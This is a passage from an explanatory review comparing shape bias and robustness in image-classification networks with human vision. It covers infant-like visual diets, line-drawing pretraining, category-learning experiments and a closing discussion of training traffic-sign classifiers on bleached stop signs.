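*Perceptual Inductive Bias Is What You Need Before Contrastive Learning* (2025), however, reports that pretraining focused on shape raised both shape bias and accuracy across 17 sets of altered images. Because both rose, this result can't show that one caused the other. The edge-map result is more informative because shape bias and accuracy did not rise together.

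### Training that imitates infant vision

Newborns see a blurred world with little contrast or colour, and their vision takes years to mature. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) collected measurements of human vision from birth to age 25. They used these to degrade the networks' training images to match a simulated age, which increased as training went on.

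The program blurs each image to imitate poor acuity and mixes it with a greyscale copy to imitate weak colour vision. For contrast, it splits the image into waves of light and dark, from coarse to fine, and deletes every wave whose power is below a threshold:

T = P × β × (1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1)

P is the power of the strongest wave, t is the age in months, and C is contrast sensitivity at that age, from 0 to 1. The constants β and λ set how severe the early limits are and how fast they ease. For example, with β = 0.0001 and C = 0.5, an image at an age below λ months loses every wave with less than 1/20,000 of the strongest wave's power. This tends to remove faint texture but keep strong outlines.

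On a collection of 280,000 photographs, this "diet" raised the shape bias of ResNet-50 from 0.32 to 0.73 with about the same accuracy. A second version reached 0.82 but lost about 4.9% in accuracy, and a third lost more accuracy to reach 0.94, close to the human figure. The team picked these versions after trying many settings, but luck in the selection is unlikely to explain much of the results, because the same settings gave 0.70, 0.83 and 0.90 on a collection of 1.5 million photographs. The diet also raised shape bias in eight other network designs, including vision transformers.

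The version with a bias of 0.82 was also much better at recognising damaged images. Lu and colleagues tested 16 kinds of damage at five levels of severity. At high severity, this version's accuracy was about twice that of the ordinary network for noise, blur and weather, and three to four times as high for faults such as pixelation and heavy compression. Such ratios can make small gains look large, since twice 10% is only 20%. As blur increased, the version's accuracy fell at about the same rate as people's.

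The training images include many blurred ones but none with added noise. The blur result is therefore partly due to practice, and the noise result is better evidence of a general benefit.

The contrast part of the diet increased shape bias the most. A network given only that part had a shape bias of 0.73, compared with 0.41 for one given only the blur. The contrast part also improved robustness the most. Shape bias and robustness rose together here, unlike in the edge-map experiment, but deleting faint detail could have caused both increases.

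The order of the images also mattered. When the team used the same range of blur, contrast and colour in random order, the network gave fewer answers based on shape. The simplest data explanation, that only the mix of training images matters, does not easily account for this, because the two networks saw much the same images overall. What a network learns first seems to affect what it learns later.

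The diet also improved recognition of shapes formed by the arrangement of objects in a scene. An ordinary ResNet-50 named the hidden shape 8.7% of the time, one trained on stylised images 14.3%, and the most shape-biased diet network 36.2%. The diet network that kept its accuracy elsewhere scored only 16.4%, so most of the gain came with a loss of that accuracy. The low score after stylised training supports the suspicion that the high shape bias of networks trained this way has little to do with global shape.

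These results show that a network can acquire a strong shape bias from poor early images, but not that people acquire theirs this way. The one piece of human evidence Lu and colleagues mention is that children whose congenital cataracts have been removed can have lasting trouble recognising how parts are arranged. They think these children may have missed part of normal visual development. They also caution that the diet simplifies what infants see.

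### Line drawings and language

Training on line drawings is another way to teach a network structure first. Li, Liu and Lee (2025), in *Learning More by Seeing Less*, converted a small collection of photographs in ten classes into drawings and trained ResNet-18 on the drawings, then on the colour photographs. The network reached 73.6% accuracy on photographs, compared with 68.8% for one trained on photographs alone. On ImageNet, with a different network, the gain was about one percentage point.

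The extra stage of training could account for some of the pretrained networks' improvement. But pretraining on pictures in the style of Matisse, Mondrian or Picasso also added a stage and helped less, so the drawings themselves probably account for part of the improvement. Li and colleagues also report more shape bias and heat maps with more compact areas of influence.

However, the network lost much of its ability to recognise outline drawings when it was then trained on photographs alone. It recognised 62.6% of the drawings after the first stage and 29.5% after the second, compared with 16.7% for a network that had never trained on drawings.

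*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* describes two ways to add information about what the classes mean to training. An ordinary label identifies a class but doesn't indicate that a cat is more like a dog than like a lorry. In the explicit method, a language model processes a description of each class, and training rewards the vision network for treating two images as similar when the descriptions of their classes are similar. In the implicit method, visual information passes through a fixed part of a language model before the final classification.

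Both methods reduced reliance on texture. The explicit method also improved robustness to adversarial changes of every strength tested, while the implicit method did worse than ordinary training against weak changes and better against strong ones.

The result most relevant to road signs comes from a test in which each of ten classes had its own colour tint in training. The ordinary network scored 16.5%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing, and the two language methods scored 18.2% and 18.5%. All three networks had apparently learned the tint instead of the objects. Particular classes of road sign also have particular colours, so this experiment suggests that describing the classes in words would do little to stop a network from relying on colour.

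### People and networks learning new categories

The interventions so far changed what networks learned, but Malhotra and colleagues also changed what people learned. They made artificial figures from coloured patches, grouped into segments that formed an overall shape, and trained people and a ResNet-50 to sort the figures into five categories. In each task the shape predicted the category, and so did one other feature, such as the colour of one segment or a patch of a certain colour in a certain place. Twenty-five people took part in each task.

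After training, the researchers showed figures that had only one of the two features, and others whose features indicated different categories. When the second feature was a patch, a segment's colour or the average size of the patches, people classified by shape. With only that second feature, they scored between 20% and 24%, compared with 20% for guessing. The network used both features but relied more on the second.

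The team then made shape less reliable, so that it predicted the category in only 80% of the training images, while the other feature always predicted it. The network now relied almost entirely on the other feature. People still used shape and still scored no better than chance without it.

Colour was different when it covered the whole figure. When both features were equally reliable, 12 people relied on shape and 13 on colour. When colour was more reliable, 7 relied on shape and 18 on colour. People therefore seem to look for features of the whole object, which need not be shape, and most learned only one. The red face of a stop sign is such a feature, so some people learning a new kind of sign may learn its colour and mostly ignore its outline.

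A further experiment removed the shape cue. People easily learned categories defined by the colour of the whole figure (98.7% correct) and partly learned those defined by patch size (52.4%), but they never learned those defined by one segment's colour or one patch. The network learned all four. Telling another group of people which feature to use, showing them each figure for three seconds instead of one and offering them a larger bonus made no clear difference. Distraction by shape therefore wasn't the only reason people failed. Remembering which of several colours belonged to which category may have been too hard.

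If data alone explained why people use shape, people should have moved towards the more reliable feature, as the network did. Defenders of the data explanation can answer that an hour or so of seeing odd figures can't outweigh a lifetime in which shape was useful. Malhotra and colleagues accept that people may learn the bias early in life. But they also tested a network that had learned a shape bias from stylised images, and it too switched to the more reliable feature, even when they let only the last of its 50 layers learn.

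The comparison is imperfect, because training on stylised images is a poor substitute for childhood visual experience and may have taught the network local contours more than whole shapes. Still, the result separates the origin of a bias from its persistence. Experience may well explain where the human bias comes from, but it doesn't yet explain why people, unlike ordinary networks, keep the bias when the evidence favours something else.

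### Blur and the goal of training

Some of the gap may have nothing to do with learning. Researchers who used the image generator Imagen as a classifier found that it had a shape bias of 0.99, and some of them attributed this to its generative training. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) points out that Imagen shrinks every picture to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. Wolff, Klein and colleagues blurred the test pictures for an ordinary CLIP model without retraining it. Its shape bias rose steadily with the blur, and its error consistency with people rose from 0.28 to as much as 0.37, above Imagen's 0.31. They estimate that this halves the remaining distance to the consistency between two people.

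One explanation for why blurring images makes a network's errors more like people's is that people see the pictures only briefly in these experiments. When a picture appears for 200 milliseconds, the human visual system passes on mainly its coarser detail, and the most effective blur removed roughly the finer detail that people miss. Part of the difference between people and networks in such tests may therefore come from the brief display. A driver has longer to look and sees finer detail. Blurring a car's camera images to make its errors more human would therefore be a bad idea, because it would erase the digits on small speed limit signs.

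Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, varied the goal of training and kept the network design and images fixed. A classifier normally learns the probability of a label y given an image x. A generative model also learns which images are likely in the first place:

log p(x, y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x)

The team trained 11 networks with different weights on the two training goals and compared them with people on six kinds of test, including shape bias, error consistency and judgements of gloss. The most human-like network was always one trained on a mixture of the two goals.

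Adding some generative training to a classifier made it more like people, although purely generative training did badly on tests of naming objects, as expected, since it uses no labels. Neither the images nor the architecture can explain the classifier's change, so the table of rival explanations leaves out at least one cause. Training a network only to predict labels may do too little to make it represent the rest of the picture.

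### Networks as models of human vision

Vision scientists disagree about what such differences mean for using networks to explain human sight. Wichmann and Geirhos reviewed the evidence in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) and called networks "promising—but not yet adequate" models of how people recognise objects at a glance. In a comparison of 52 networks, those trained on the largest datasets came close to human accuracy on distorted images, and two exceeded it overall. But even the best networks' errors were about half as consistent with people's errors as people's errors were with one another's. Networks also had trouble with unusual viewpoints and with tiny adversarial changes that people wouldn't notice.

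Enthusiasts have called networks the best current models of visual processing in the primate brain, mainly because they predict brain cell activity well. Critics, including Bowers, who co-authored the experiments with artificial figures, see "deep problems with neural network models of human vision". Wichmann and Geirhos reply that the two sides often want different things from a model. Networks predict which objects people will recognise better than any earlier model did, but they explain little, because nobody can easily say how millions of connections produce an answer.

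They also object to conclusions drawn from a single failure. If AlexNet can't do a task, another design or training set might still succeed. This objection applies to the experiments by Baker and colleagues on silhouettes and rearranged parts, which used AlexNet and VGG-19. It also weakens the architecture explanation more generally. It is weaker against Malhotra and colleagues, who found the same pattern in several CNN designs, although they too tested only a small part of what is possible.

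The robustness part of the 2023 verdict has become outdated fastest. Wolff and colleagues note that recent models outperform people on some kinds of distortion. The difference in error patterns remains, but it is becoming harder to interpret, because a network that is more accurate than people can't make all the same errors. Suppose a person gets 800 of 1,000 images right and a network 950, and all 50 of the network's errors are on images that the person also got wrong. They agree on 850 images, and their accuracies alone would produce agreement on 770, so the highest possible score for the pair is κ = (0.85 − 0.77) / (1 − 0.77), or about 0.35. A low score can therefore reflect the network's higher accuracy rather than a different way of recognising images.

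### Adding bleached signs to the training set

If the data explanation is right, adding photographs of bleached stop signs to a classifier's training set should help it recognise bleached stop signs, at least. The network could no longer identify every stop sign by its red colour, so it would have to use a feature that survives fading. The distortion experiments support this, since networks trained on one kind of damage became better than people at handling it. Training on simulated wear also more than halved one sign classifier's errors on real damaged signs.

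The number of different signs matters more than the number of photographs. In a collection like GTSRB, 30 bleached images may all show one physical sign, and a network could learn to recognise the hedge behind it. Using a computer to fade images of many clean signs avoids this. The program should fade only the plate, because a network trained on pictures that are pale all over learns about overexposure instead of fading.

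Fading only the stop signs would also be a mistake, because paleness would then predict "stop", much as the tint predicted the class in the language experiment. The network might label a bleached yield sign as a stop sign. Fading every class to a similar degree removes that shortcut.

Even then, the network might rely on a trace of pink, the faint letters or a few blunt corners instead of learning the octagon. Researchers could check this by fading the signs in half of the classes during training and testing the network on faded signs from the other half. It should recognise many of them only if it has learned to rely on outlines in general, rather than just what a pale stop sign looks like.

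Some failures would remain whatever the network learned from bleached signs. This training probably wouldn't help much with rust, snow or branches, because training on one distortion seldom carries over to others. If the digits of a speed limit sign have faded completely, the network can only learn which limit is most common among such signs, and it would do better to give no answer. A stop sign a few pixels wide has no visible corners to learn from. A detector that misses pale signs needs its own training on whole scenes.

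The benefit could also disappear later. People in the artificial-figure experiments kept using shape when another feature predicted the category better, but the networks switched to that feature, and the network trained on line drawings lost much of what it had learned about the drawings. If engineers retrain the sign classifier on clean signs from another country, red will again be enough to identify nearly every stop sign, and the network may rely on it again. To prevent this, engineers would have to keep the bleached signs in the training set at every update.
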